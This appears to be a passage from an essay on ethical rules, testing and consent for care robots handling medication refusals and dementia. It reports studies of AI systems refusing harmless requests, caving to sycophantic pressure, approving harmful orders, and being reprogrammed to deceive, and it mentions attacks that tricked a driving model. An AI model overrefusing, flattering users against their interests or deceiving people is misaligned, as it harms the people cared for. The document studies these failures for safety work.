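The last option is a fixed limit outside any model. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for humanoids working beside people, contrasts language models with systems that only allow or deny an action. Language models can err by refusing safe actions or by breaking safety rules. The benchmark's designers suggest leaving judgements about context to the model and hard limits to a fixed monitor.

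Most fixed limits are ordinary safety features, but some also protect moral interests. If the robot's phone program holds only the numbers that a resident has approved, and she has not approved her son's, nobody can persuade the robot to call him. *MEMOR-E* (2026) describes a robot for people with Alzheimer's disease that has a broader limit, which is that it does not dispense medicine or handle objects.

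### What changes when the rule is a sentence

The Andersons' medication principle always gives the same answer for the same scores. A rule written as a sentence contains no scores, so the language model applying it has to determine what counts as harm.

Sermanet and colleagues connected a language model to a video call and asked it to check instructions against a list of rules. It correctly allowed someone to cut a banana with a knife and correctly objected to using the knife on a hand, citing the rule "I should avoid harming living things". In other trials it refused to let anyone cut the banana, because another rule protected fragile items, and it objected to cutting an egg because it counted the egg as a living thing. The researchers call the refusal over the banana a failure of common sense, but they call the objection over the egg a moral judgement on which people differ.

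Both mistakes came from reading a reasonable rule too literally. A care robot could make the same kind of mistake by refusing to give a man his walking stick because he might fall while using it. But the same rule about living things also covered a hand on a chopping board, though nobody had listed hands or chopping boards. With a computed principle, someone would have had to score that case or specify how to recognise it.

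### Robot constitutions

Sermanet and colleagues give the model a list of behavioural rules in ordinary language with each question, and they call this list a constitution. People can write one by hand, as Isaac Asimov did with his three laws of robotics, but the researchers wanted rules that came from everyday scenes. They started with photographs of homes and offices and asked a model to suggest a change that would make each scene risky, such as adding a chainsaw to a table. After an image generator made the change, the first model wrote good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. One of these rules was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

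This produced far too many rules, so a model went through them one at a time and kept only those that added something new and did not conflict with the rules already kept. The researchers also had a model revise the rules by repeatedly generating a situation in which following a rule would be wrong and writing an amendment to deal with it. For example, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which could prevent it from performing life-saving surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

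The researchers tested the rules on ASIMOV, a benchmark of pictures paired with instructions, questions drawn from American hospital records of injuries, and moral dilemmas. The model is asked whether an instruction is undesirable or, if given a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. Its score is the percentage of answers that match people's judgements, so guessing would get about 50%.

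They also ran the test with a prompt that told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying its constitution. This shows how much guidance the rules themselves provide, because the model can no longer rely on its own sense of right and wrong. The scores below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model.

| Rules given to the model | Normal score | Score with good and bad reversed |
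|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet and colleagues' headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the last row. Without a constitution, the average is 58.6%, but most of the difference comes from the reversed test. In normal use, the best-known result is a gain of about four points. Even that is uncertain, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question and because the researchers compared 339 constitutions, so the top one probably scored highest partly by luck.

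The model agreed with people on 87.7% of instructions, so it disagreed on about one in eight. If a robot were only that accurate in judging refusals of medicine, a home with 40 refusals a week could expect about five wrong decisions a week.

More rules did not always help. The 32 unamended rules scored lower than having no rules in the normal test, and ten rounds of amendment lowered the average score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. The winning constitution is about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. A two-line constitution about what a good person would do, amended once, scored 88.8% in the normal test but only 61.3% when good and bad were reversed. A home that trusts the model's values can therefore use a short constitution that residents can read. The long one is mainly useful if the model has gone wrong or someone has tampered with it.

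Generated rules can also conflict with each other. One constitution begins with a rule that the robot must always put human safety and well-being first, and a later rule requires it to obtain consent before doing anything. If a resident refuses both her heart tablet and a call to the nurse, the robot cannot follow both rules. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge such conflicts and leave the problem to future work. They also say that people should review any constitution before using it, and that their own are for research only.

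A separate experiment used a second model to check seven driving situations in which an attacker had tricked the main model into a dangerous command, such as hitting a pedestrian. Without a constitution or special prompting, the checker judged five of the seven correctly. Still without a constitution, it judged all seven correctly when prompted to reason step by step and to ignore claims that the situation was not real. It also got all seven right with one generated constitution and no extra prompts. Seven cases are very few, but they suggest that much of the benefit comes from checking the camera images a second time.

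A written constitution cannot help a robot that cannot check what it is told. If someone says a parcel contains a cake and the robot cannot look inside, it has no way to tell whether its rule against delivering bombs applies. A care robot has the same problem when a visitor says the doctor has stopped a prescription and the robot cannot confirm it.

### Later versions of the benchmark

ASIMOV-2.0 tests whether models understand injuries, follow limits that apply to a particular robot's body, and notice danger developing in a video. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, reports that models did worse on the test with video than with text, none reasoned adequately about a specific robot's physical limits, and small models that run on the robot did worse than large ones in a data centre. This last result makes it harder to choose a model for a private home, because a small one could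 keep the camera images in the house but might be worse at recognising danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal and colleagues, 2025) treats closing these gaps as necessary for such systems to meet the engineering standards for safety functions.

In July 2026 Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, which, according to Parada, measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a human for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help matters in care because it is often the right response when a person's refusal is ambiguous. Parada also reports that the new model is better at stopping a robot when someone comes too close. This is sensible in a warehouse, but a robot that helps people out of chairs has to come close to them and must not stop halfway through.

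### Taking away a walking frame

A robot ordered to take away a seated person's walking frame can do so without breaking any force limit, because it touches nobody and the frame is light. But the person can then no longer get up safely, so the robot has to consider what the frame is for to recognise that the order is harmful.

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) tested whether language models would accept dangerous, violent or unlawful requests made in free-form language. The models accepted orders to take people's mobility aids and orders involving sexual predation. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

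Another set of tests gave the models personal details about people and asked for judgements a robot might need, for example about facial expressions, how close to stand, rescue and help at home. Some outputs described "mute" people as untrustworthy, but not "able-bodied" people. In a nursing home, a robot with this bias might believe one resident's account of a missed tablet and doubt another's. A rule about medicines would not correct this, because the mistake happens before the robot applies the rule.

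These models are old. Promptfoo's *LLM Robot Bias & Violence* (2024), an entry in a software company's vulnerability database, lists them as GPT-3.5, text-davinci-003, GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The results show what to test for, but a buyer cannot use them to predict how a current robot would respond.

### Newer models in care situations

Nakao and Takemoto tested 72 later models in a hospital simulation, giving each one 270 harmful orders, 30 in each of nine categories. The orders included ignoring an emergency alarm, showing a patient's health records on the room's television, and refusing water to a patient who speaks a foreign language. They used another model, GPT-5.4, to judge whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. On average, the models broke at least one principle in 54.4% of cases. The safest did so in 6.3%, or 17 of the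 270.

Newer models were generally safer, which is a reason for caution about the older study. A version of GPT-3.5 broke a principle in 93.3% of cases, while the seven Claude models averaged 13.5%. The median was 23.7% for models that their developers keep private and 72.8% for models that anyone can download. Extra training on medical text made no significant difference overall. Orders involving emergency delays or tampering with devices were among the hardest for models to refuse, perhaps because they can sound routine. A request to turn up a patient's oxygen might be proper from a doctor and dangerous from a visitor, so the robot has to know who is speaking.

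Nakao and Takemoto also gave the 17 models with the worst results written instructions to be a responsible AI and not to generate harmful content. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One small medical model became useless because its refusal rate for harmless orders rose from 7% to 96.3%. A general instruction to behave well achieves little, though a more specific rule might work better, and stronger models might follow it more reliably.

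Stronger models also refuse too often. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of harmless orders in the simulation. A care robot that refuses a harmless request on ethical grounds, such as a resident's request for a glass of water, is not providing good care.

None of this directly tests what happens when a patient says no. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, come closer, though they tested text advisers, not robots. They wrote 450 cases about older people, children and animals, and had a simulated carer ask for an option worse than the one the clinical evidence supported. They counted only cases in which the model had given good advice before the carer expressed any preference. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of these cases at its first reply to the carer's request, in 42.0% after one more message and in 70.2% by the fifth reply.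 GPT-5.6 Sol gave inappropriate advice in 33.9% by the fifth reply, but in 65.2% if the carer also stressed practical difficulties.

For 112 of the cases about older people, the researchers compared a patient asking for the worse option with an adult child asking for it. The effect was similar. This is worrying because a care robot should not treat the two requests alike. A robot that agrees when a clear-minded woman asks to skip her tablet may be respecting her autonomy, even if the benchmark counts this as inappropriate care, but her autonomy gives it no reason to agree when the request comes from her son. The models often failed to ask what the patient wanted.

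Kolb (2026), in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, found a similar weakness in advice about distress. Some nursing homes install fake bus stops so that agitated people with dementia will sit and wait instead of trying to leave. Kolb asked four models about these bus stops in five ways, from a neutral question to a request for help from an experienced ward manager whose team was already in favour. A good answer would mention points such as the deception, the need to assess each person, and honest alternatives. On a seven-point scale, GPT-5 fell from 7.0 on the neutral question to 4.0 on the manager's request, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 5.4 to 1.6, and Mistral Large from 6.0 to 0.2.

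Part of this drop may have occurred because the manager asked for help with installation rather than an ethical assessment. Kolb also used one of the four models as the judge. But a nursing home robot would get its instructions from people much like this manager, so it should consider the resident even when the question isn't neutral.

More recent models still make many mistakes about physical safety. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5, the best of their comparison models, made completely correct decisions in 56.1% of single scenes and 61.5% of longer tasks. The tasks are not specific to care.

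### What a maker's published rules cover

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the document that accompanies its reasoning model, tells users not to rely on the company's robotics models for safety-critical work and names healthcare as an example. A company that built an insulin reminder on this model would have to explain why the restriction did not apply. The document does not make clear whether reminding someone at home to take vitamins counts as healthcare.

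It also refers to content policies and reports gains in following safety instructions. This is useful to a developer, but a resident cannot learn from it what the robot will do when she refuses a tablet. That depends largely on the instructions the robot's manufacturer adds. A nursing home should ask to see these in full, along with the name and version of the model, because the same instruction may produce different behaviour after an update.

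### One written rule, word by word

Suppose a home gives its robot the rule "respect the person's refusal unless serious harm would follow". The robot brings Rosa her blood-pressure tablet, and she says, "Take it away, it makes me dizzy." The model has to interpret almost every word of the rule, even though it sounds clear.

| Words in the rule | What the model must decide about Rosa |
|---|---|
| "respect" | Whether it may explain the risk or ask again later, and whether telling the nurse would be disrespectful |
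| "the person's" | Whose answer counts if her daughter says, "She'll take it, just leave it there" |
| "refusal" | Whether she is refusing the tablet for good, putting it off or reporting a side effect |
| "serious" | Whether a higher risk of a stroke some years from now is enough |
| "harm" | Whether to count a fall caused by the dizziness, or her distress if the robot keeps asking |
| "would follow" | Whether to consider this one tablet or the fourth she has missed this week |

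The rule also doesn't specify what the robot should do once the "unless" clause allows it to stop respecting the refusal. The robot could call the nurse, plead with Rosa or hide the tablet in her yoghurt, and still follow the rule as written.

Dizziness can be a sign that the dose is too high, so a nurse would ask about it before urging a patient to take missed tablets. A robot that checks only for missed tablets could urge her to take something that is harming her.

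The home can remove most of these decisions from the model. Rosa's nurse decides which missed medicines are urgent and how many missed doses of the others matter, and an ordinary program stores the list and does the counting. Rosa chooses whom the robot may call. The written rule then becomes longer but easier to follow:

- If Rosa declines a tablet, ask once whether she means later or not at all.
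- If she mentions a side effect, do not encourage her to take the tablet. Offer to call the nurse.
- If the program marks the missed dose as urgent, tell Rosa that you are calling the nurse, and call.
- Otherwise, drop the subject until the next dose is due.
- Never hide medicine, mislead her about it or use force.

The model now mainly has to sort Rosa's reply into "later", "not at all", "side effect" or "unclear". The robot can send unclear replies to staff if Rosa has agreed to this. The home can test the sorting by giving the robot real replies from residents and counting its mistakes. Testing its judgments of "serious harm" this way would be much harder.

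The longer rule covers fewer situations than the original sentence. It does not cover cases where Rosa says she has already taken the tablet, or is crying when the robot arrives. The home could keep the general rule for these cases, but the model would then have to interpret "serious harm" again in situations where nobody has checked its judgement. It is safer for the robot to put the tablet away and fetch someone.

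## Finding where the rules would harm the person cared for

Rosa's five instructions about her blood-pressure tablet could still hurt her. If she says the tablet makes her dizzy and turns down the offer of a nurse, the robot drops the subject, as the instructions require. Nobody hears about the dizziness until the program has counted enough missed doses or she falls. A home needs to find gaps like this before the robot reaches her room.

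### Unpleasant results and harmful ones

Some bad results are unpleasant, as when the robot nags, tells a nurse something the person wanted to keep quiet, or records more of someone's day than anybody needs. Others are harmful, such as a missed treatment, restraint, or a person starting to avoid care altogether. Unpleasant results still matter, since people can lose a lot of privacy without any injury, but they call for a different response. A resident can usually deal with nagging by changing a setting. If a rule has led to a missed dose of insulin, the home should switch the rule off and find out what happened.

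Complaints are a poor guide to harm. A man who hears the same reminder six times will complain, but if the robot wrongly accepts his refusal of a heart tablet, he has nothing to complain about because he got what he asked for. A home that changes the robot's rules only when people complain will tend to end up with a robot that is pleasant but leaves people untreated.

Restraint can also be easy to miss. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) describes research in Norwegian nursing homes, where some carers kept residents from wandering by seating them in chairs too deep and low to get out of alone. Even a robot without arms could do something similar. If it has a rule to prevent falls, it might stop in a doorway or keep suggesting that a resident sit down again. Her family might notice only that she walks less than she used to.

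Nagging can also cause harm. A resident who is tired of the questions may hide his tablets to end the conversation, or stop telling the robot how he feels because he knows the nurse will hear about it.

### Six ways a rule goes wrong

The examples in this table are invented, but each failure has a sign that staff or family could watch for.

| What goes wrong | Example | What staff or family would notice |
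|---|---|---|
| A value is missing | The robot weighs health and autonomy but not dignity, and reminds a woman about her incontinence pads in the lounge | She stops coming to the lounge |
| The weights are another person's | The home moves Karl's robot to Rosa's room without clearing his value profile, so it phones the nurse about her refusals | Rosa keeps trying to cancel the calls |
| The robot misreads the situation | A daughter gives her father his tablet at breakfast. The robot does not see this and reminds him, so he takes another | The packet runs out early |
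| The rule is too rigid | The robot accepts one refusal for the whole day, but the man refuses everything before his first coffee | Staff who ask him later get a yes |
| Two rules conflict | The robot must report dangerous refusals but must share nothing without consent | It hesitates, or treats identical refusals differently |
| Someone alters a rule | A son replaces the nurse's phone number with his own | The nurse's calls suddenly stop |

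A robot's misreadings can be hard to spot because its own records will look fine. Murray, Thompson and colleagues (2024) observed staff on two dementia wards in north-east England for *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies*. One patient let a nurse put painkillers in her mouth and later spat them out. She did this so often that the ward had assigned someone to watch her. A robot that saw the tablets go in would have recorded a dose, so its rule about missed doses would not have applied.

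Missing values are hard to find because nobody can list what they haven't thought of. In *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 studies with 558 participants and found a problem that few designers would have predicted. Some people took a robot cat's meowing as a request and became distressed when they could not meet it. Another person worried about being unable to breastfeed a crying robot baby. These robots caused distress without following a moral rule, and a rule to keep lonely people engaged could make things worse if its designers had not counted worry about the robot as a harm.

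The same sign can also have several causes. An unwanted call about Rosa might come from Karl's weights, a misheard reply or a change to the contact list, so staff need a record of why the robot acted. Dennis and Fisher note that GenEth can provide one. Staff can then see whether to correct a score or the principle itself.

### A small change in a score

A rule that staff can read in full may still fail at particular scores. When a patient refused a vitamin, the differences between notifying the nurse and keeping quiet were 0 for harm, 2 for benefit and −2 for autonomy. The refusal stood because the Andersons' principle favours notifying only if harm is at least 1, if benefit is at least 3, or if harm, benefit and autonomy are at least −1, −3 and −1 respectively.

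Suppose a blood test now shows that the resident has a mild deficiency, and someone lowers the harm score for keeping quiet from 0 to −1. The harm differential rises to 1, so notifying now satisfies the first condition, no matter how much autonomy the resident would lose.

If we swap the two actions, keeping quiet has differentials of (−1, −2, 2), which satisfy the third condition. The principle therefore makes each action preferable to the other, so it doesn't rank them.

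| Harm differential | Notifying | Keeping quiet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2, −2) does not qualify | (0, −2, 2) qualifies | The refusal stands |
| 1 | (1, 2, −2) qualifies | (−1, −2, 2) qualifies | A tie |
| 2 | (2, 2, −2) qualifies | (−2, −2, 2) does not qualify | The robot notifies the nurse |

The robot may choose either of two tied actions, so it might tell the nurse on Monday and keep quiet on Tuesday, even though nothing about the resident has changed.

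This check is the author's own arithmetic, using the Andersons' published minimums. It is easy to extend because the scales allow only 5 × 9 × 5 = 225 combinations of differentials. Of these, 111 produce a tie, though many would never arise in practice. Raising two minimums in the third condition, from −1 to 0 for harm and from −3 to −2 for benefit, cuts the ties to 55. The robot then notifies the nurse about the deficiency, and its answers for the ordinary vitamin, the insulin and the drug for stiffness stay the same. But GenEth set the old minimums to fit cases on which ethicists had agreed, so anyone who changes them should run those cases again. The robot should ask a person if a tie remains.

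### "Never deceive" in dementia care

Suppose a woman with dementia asks the robot where her husband is, and he died four years ago. If the robot has the rule "never deceive", it may tell her that he died. She might grieve as if she had never heard the news, forget it, and ask again the next evening. If the robot has a rule to prevent distress instead, it might say he will be home at six. If it has both rules, they conflict here, and the designer still has to decide what it should do.

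Carers often face this problem, and many of them lie. In *Truthfulness and the person living with dementia*, Hughes (2021) cites a British survey in which 96% of nurses and care staff had lied to people with dementia. Murray and colleagues recorded 250 untruths in 338 hours, or about one every 80 minutes. They counted anything short of the whole truth, including "See you later alligator", so staff deceived patients less often than this figure suggests.

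*Disclosure of Spousal Death to Patients with Dementia*, a study of care managers, gives reasons for and against telling people with dementia that their spouse has died. Telling them respects their right to know, lets them attend the funeral, and may make the absence less confusing. But someone who forgets may go through the shock repeatedly.

Two British charities recommend staying close to the truth without making honesty an absolute rule. *What is Truth?* (Kirtley and Williamson, 2016) reports on a Mental Health Foundation inquiry whose 21 panel members included people with dementia. The panel arranged possible responses on a scale from telling the whole truth to lying, with looking for another meaning in what the person says, distracting them, and going along with their belief in between. Carers should start as near the truth as they can and move along the scale only if the truth causes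 unnecessary distress. They should tell outright lies only in extreme circumstances, to avoid physical or psychological harm. Alzheimer's Society's *Is it okay to lie to someone with dementia?* gives similar advice and compares such lies to antipsychotic drugs, which carers should use rarely and with great care.

Hughes, who has 25 years of clinical experience with dementia, thinks carers lie too readily. He describes a man whose wife died soon after he moved into a care home. His sons insisted that staff not tell him, and he became so agitated and violent that he needed medication. Then a member of staff told him. He was very upset, but he calmed down, came off the medication and attended a small memorial for his wife. Hughes does not want an absolute ban on lying, though, because he also recalls a man who would have needed a forced injection if staff had not lied to him.

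The member of staff saw that the sons' instruction was failing and broke it. A robot in that home would have followed the instruction every day, and the man would have stayed agitated. However, we can't tell from one clinician's memories how often the truth calms people.

Lying about medicines is a special case because it can take away the person's chance to refuse. *Therapeutic lying*, a survey of Brazilian speech and language therapists, lists refusal of drugs among their reasons for telling untruths. Murray and colleagues describe three attempts to get patients on the wards to take medicines. One nurse kindly offered paracetamol as "a little drink", and the patient took it. Another sighed and told a patient who spat out her painkillers that her daughter had rung to insist she take them. Two others told an agitated man that the doctor said he had to take his tablets, and he took none.

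Murray and colleagues conclude that lies worked when carers were warm and wanted to meet the patient's needs, whereas these last three nurses mainly wanted to finish the job. This is plausible, but the researcher who observed the staff also interpreted their motives, which makes the link between motives and results less certain. If the link is real, a robot that copied the kind nurse's words might not get the same result. The lie that worked is also the most troubling of the three, because the patient never knew there was a medicine to refuse.

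For *To Lie or Not to Lie*, Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020) held focus groups with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. They all rejected lying intended to deceive, but they accepted a "good lie" if the carer knew the person and wanted to spare them distress. A robot can store facts about someone's life, but the participants probably meant more than that by knowing the person.

Cox and colleagues discuss whether robots should tell such lies and reach no firm conclusion. A robot would have to judge how impaired each person was and whether the truth would help them. It would also need new stories, because repeating a lie can make it less effective. Cox and colleagues add that carers sometimes deceive people because they are short of time, which is a weak excuse for a robot. They also cite the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who would allow a robot to deceive patients only if this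 served their interests, increased their autonomy, did no harm and was transparent. A lie about a dead husband would probably fail the transparency condition, since it comforts his widow only if she believes it.

A robot can also mislead people without saying anything false. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* distinguishes between lying about the world, hiding what the robot does, such as recording people, and pretending to have feelings. Comforting someone may sometimes justify a lie about the world, but not secret recording. A robot's appearance can mislead too. Wang and colleagues describe a participant who recognised a robot cat as a machine on some days and took it for a real cat on others, so explaining what it is only on the first day isn't enough. Only seven of their 26 studies describe how staff introduced the robot, and in one of these the caregiver introduced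 it much like a human baby.

The safest rule is for the robot neither to invent comforting stories nor to break the news of a death. When the woman asks for her husband, it can say that she seems to miss him, ask what he was like, and offer to fetch someone. The staff, who know her, can then decide what to tell her and keep their answers consistent. If she asks whether the robot is alive, it should say that it is a machine. Designers need to state these rules explicitly, because a language model might apply "never deceive" so literally that it treats changing the subject as a lie.

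On some nights a lie would have calmed her faster. The home should record how often she asks and how upset she is afterwards, because rising distress would show that the rule is failing and that she needs more company in the evenings.

### When someone changes the rules

A robot with good rules may start to deceive people if someone alters its program. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed that this alteration can be small. Their three experiments used two small humanoid robots. One stood in for a human who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other knew the answer and, about once a second, predicted the result of each action it could take.

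In the first experiment, the robot chose whatever was best for the stand-in. If the stand-in headed for the wrong button, the robot waved and pointed to the right one. For the second experiment, Vanderelst and Winfield changed a single line of the program so that the robot valued only its own reward. It went to the correct button and ignored the stand-in's choice. For the third, they changed the same line to make the robot value the stand-in's losses. It pointed to the wrong button whenever the stand-in was heading for the right one.

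The stand-in was programmed to go wherever the robot pointed, so we cannot tell from the experiments how easily a person would be fooled. They do show that a robot can use the same predictions to help or to harm. A robot that can predict which words will persuade Rosa to take her tablet could also use those predictions to sell her a useless supplement.

These results changed Winfield's mind about ethical robots. In 2016 he thought their benefits outweighed the risks, but by 2018 he seriously doubted whether robots in safety-critical roles, such as driverless cars, should make ethical decisions. He describes three risks in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018). A manufacturer might build in behaviour that exploits vulnerable users, a user or technician might choose harmful settings, or a hacker might change the rules. He considers hacking the most serious,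 and thinks explicit ethical rules make a robot especially vulnerable to it because a few rules control so much of its behaviour.

To prevent harmful settings, Winfield would not let users or support engineers adjust the robot's ethics. This would rule out Misselhorn's value profile, and Rosa would have to live with somebody else's priorities. It seems better to let her choose how often the robot asks and whom it tells, but to lock the list of urgent medicines and the ban on force. The robot should also log every change.

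Leaving out moral rules would not make a robot safe from tampering. A thief who hacks a simple reminder robot without them can still redirect its calls. Winfield himself says that robots need ethical governance whether or not they have ethical rules, and that people are always responsible for how robots behave. Governance means regulation, law, and checks by the people who make and use the robot. Such governance is the best reply to his doubts, though he fears that even strong governance may not be enough. The reply is more convincing for care robots than for cars, because a care robot usually has time to stop and call someone. A short list of rules may attract hackers, but a nurse can check it against the approved copy in a few minutes.

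As a safeguard, the robot can confirm its rules with a secure server, but designers must decide what happens if the check fails. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest disabling the robot, while Winfield's later article suggests letting it carry on without its ethical rules. Neither is good enough for a robot that is helping someone out of a chair. It should finish the movement safely, stop handling refusals and call staff.

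### What the tests can miss

Anderson and Anderson propose testing a principle by comparing the answers it produces with those of ethicists. They call this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for intelligent. They put 28 multiple-choice questions from four fields to five ethicists. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88%) agreed with the machine's.

This is less impressive than it looks, because 60% of the questions came from cases the system had been trained on, and one of the five ethicists had worked on the project. If all 17 disagreements were about new cases, the ethicists agreed with the system in about 39 of their 56 answers on those cases, or 70%. If the project's ethicist agreed with the system every time, the other four agreed with it in 95 of their 112 answers, or 85%.

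The questions also supplied the facts, so the test could not show whether a robot would notice a hidden tablet. Agreement among ethicists does not show that residents would accept the result, especially on privacy, where the public is divided.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program always has a certain property, such as never phoning anyone the resident has not approved. One method is to have a computer go through every state the program can reach, much like checking all 225 combinations of differentials. This finds failures that nobody thought to test for. But the proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, and it usually assumes that the robot's information is correct. A robot could pass this check and still phone an approved daughter about another resident's tablets. A program that counts missed doses is also much easier to verify than a language model that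 decides whether Rosa meant "later" or "never".

Simulation can test a rule against thousands of refusals without risk to anyone. Ramanayake and Nallur found this way that their robot would keep asking endlessly. But a simulated resident does only what its programmer thought of. If nobody programs it to spit out tablets or mishear the question, the test will not cover these problems.

In a supervised trial, the robot works with real residents while a member of staff watches and can step in. The robot has to deal with mumbled answers, interruptions by visitors and changes of mind. The main weakness is that serious mistakes may be too rare to show up. As a rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *n* independent cases, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. After 60 refusals without a harmful mistake, the rate could still be 5%, which would mean two harmful mistakes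 a week in a home with 40 refusals a week. Supervision can also hide problems, since a resident may take a tablet only because a nurse is in the room. Some effects, such as a gradual withdrawal from care, may take months to appear.

### A short test plan

The cheapest tests should come first, so that residents do not have to discover faults that a computer or a conversation could have found.

1. For each rule, go through the six kinds of failure with the resident, a relative if the resident agrees, and a nurse. Write down the worst result of each and the sign to watch for.
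2. Have a programmer run every possible combination of scores, in both directions. Correct any tie that could occur in practice, or make the robot ask a person.
3. Verify the fixed limits, such as who the robot may phone and which refusals it must report.
4. Test the rule on cases that nobody used to write it. Ask the resident, a clinician and an ethicist from outside the project to judge the answers separately, and count harmful mistakes apart from unpleasant ones.
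5. Change one fact at a time in a simulation. For example, the son gives the order instead of his mother, or she has already taken the tablet.
6. Ask someone to try to alter the rules without permission. The robot should block the change or alert staff.
7. Let the robot record what it would do for a few weeks while staff handle every refusal. Compare its decisions with theirs, and check some of its records against the medicine actually left in the packet.
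8. Begin a supervised trial with medicines that are safe to miss. Switch the rule off after any missed urgent treatment, any restraint, or any sign that the resident is avoiding care. If the robot is only annoying, let the resident change the setting.
9. Repeat the relevant tests whenever the software, the medicines or the resident's condition changes.

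## Setting consent, human override and responsibility before use

Even a supervised trial exposes residents to the robot's rules, so before the trial starts, the home needs to know who has agreed to the robot and to what, who can stop it, who will come when it calls for help, and who will be accountable to a resident harmed by a rule.

### What the person agrees to

The German Ethics Council thinks people should learn about a home's technology before they move in. Staff should explain how the robot is likely to benefit that particular person, what the alternatives are, and what happens if they say no. The council also warns that people who have agreed to monitoring may still be unsure when and where a device is recording them.

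"Do you mind having the robot?" is too vague a question, because someone may enjoy a robot's company but object to its records, or accept the records but object to a rule that sends those records to a nurse. The moral rule needs its own question, such as "If you turn down your heart tablet, the robot will phone the nurse. Is that all right?" A resident who says no should get the same tablets from a member of staff.

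Only some residents with dementia can answer this question. Largent, Morain and Karlawish (2026) wrote *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* for researchers in the United States, but their account of capacity is just as useful in a care home. To make a decision, people must understand the information, appreciate that it applies to them, weigh the options and communicate a consistent choice. Capacity depends on the decision, and riskier decisions may require more of it. A woman might be able to decide whether the robot comes in this morning but not who should receive its records for the next year.

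A diagnosis or memory score can't settle whether someone can consent, according to Largent and colleagues, but researchers sometimes use such a score anyway. In the Japanese study *Positive Emotional Responses to Socially Assistive Robots in People With Dementia*, participants with a dementia rating of 0 or 1 gave their own consent. Families consented for those rated 2 or 3, and the researchers also sought the person's approval. Using a score is quick and consistent, but it could take a choice away from someone who is able to make it. A home can instead ask the resident to say in her own words what the robot will do if she refuses a tablet. It helps to ask early in the day, since dementia symptoms can worsen in the late afternoon, and to let someone she trusts sit with her. If the rule is still too complicated, she may be able to choose who decides for her, which is often an easier decision.

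### Reading assent from behaviour

Assent is a sign of willingness from someone who cannot give full consent. In *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health*, Hung, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe how they looked for assent while studying two companion robots, the seal Paro and the wheeled Lovot, in Canadian care homes. In their approach, which they call relational process consent, researchers keep checking whether the person wants to go on, with help from staff who know them, instead of collecting one signature at the start.

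Mr Lee, who had advanced dementia, could not sign a form and had no relative to sign for him. A care aide noticed that he smiled and leaned forward when other residents were with the robot, and remembered that he liked touching things. She argued that he should take part. During his sessions, she and the researcher watched for signs of discomfort, such as turning away, and for signs of pleasure, such as laughing or reaching out.

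Hung and colleagues acknowledge that observers can misread such signs, as happened with another resident in their paper. Mrs Zhang, who spoke Mandarin, used to sit and smile at the Paro sessions. The English-speaking staff assumed she would get nothing out of the sessions, so they never invited her. When a researcher did, she hugged the robot and told it about her cat. Staff who are familiar to a resident interpret these signs well only if they have taken an interest in the person.

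One precaution is to learn beforehand how each person usually shows agreement, well-being and distress. *Living restricted lives*, a study of English care homes during the pandemic, used a version of the nurse researcher Jan Dewing's consent process, which begins with these signs and the person's life story. Another precaution is to involve someone with no stake in the robot. In *The Impact of Implementing a Namaste Care Intervention in UK Care Homes*, which tested a dementia care programme, a relative or friend unconnected to the care and research teams advised on what each person would want.

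Assent covers very little, even when it is read correctly. Mr Lee's smile was good evidence that he liked Lovot, but it could not show that he would let a robot tell a nurse about his refusals. A rule allowing such reports needs the agreement of someone with the legal authority to decide for him. Largent and colleagues say the same about research in the United States, where assent alone is not enough to enrol anyone. They recognise that this can shut out people who have no representative, an injustice that also worries Hung and colleagues. It seems reasonable to accept assent for half an hour with a robot pet while staff watch, but to require an independent representative for a robot that reports on people.

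Representatives can also make bad decisions. Kropf (2025), in *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, argues that they should base their decisions on the values the person has lived by, and must be able to justify those decisions to others. In one of the Canadian homes, a man was embarrassed to see his mother playing with Paro, although she was enjoying herself. He accepted it after talking with his siblings. If the home had asked only him, she would have lost something she liked because he was uncomfortable.

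### When agreement ends

People can withdraw without giving a reason. Largent and colleagues think a sustained objection should normally be decisive, even if the representative wants to continue. An objection can be hard to recognise, because a man who walks out may dislike the robot or be agitated for some other reason. Staff can try to find out what is bothering him and put it right, but they should not coax him. If they still aren't sure, they should treat his behaviour as a no. *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads* followed a similar rule in Sweden. It sought assent close to each filming, and its procedure was to leave out anyone whose response was uncertain.

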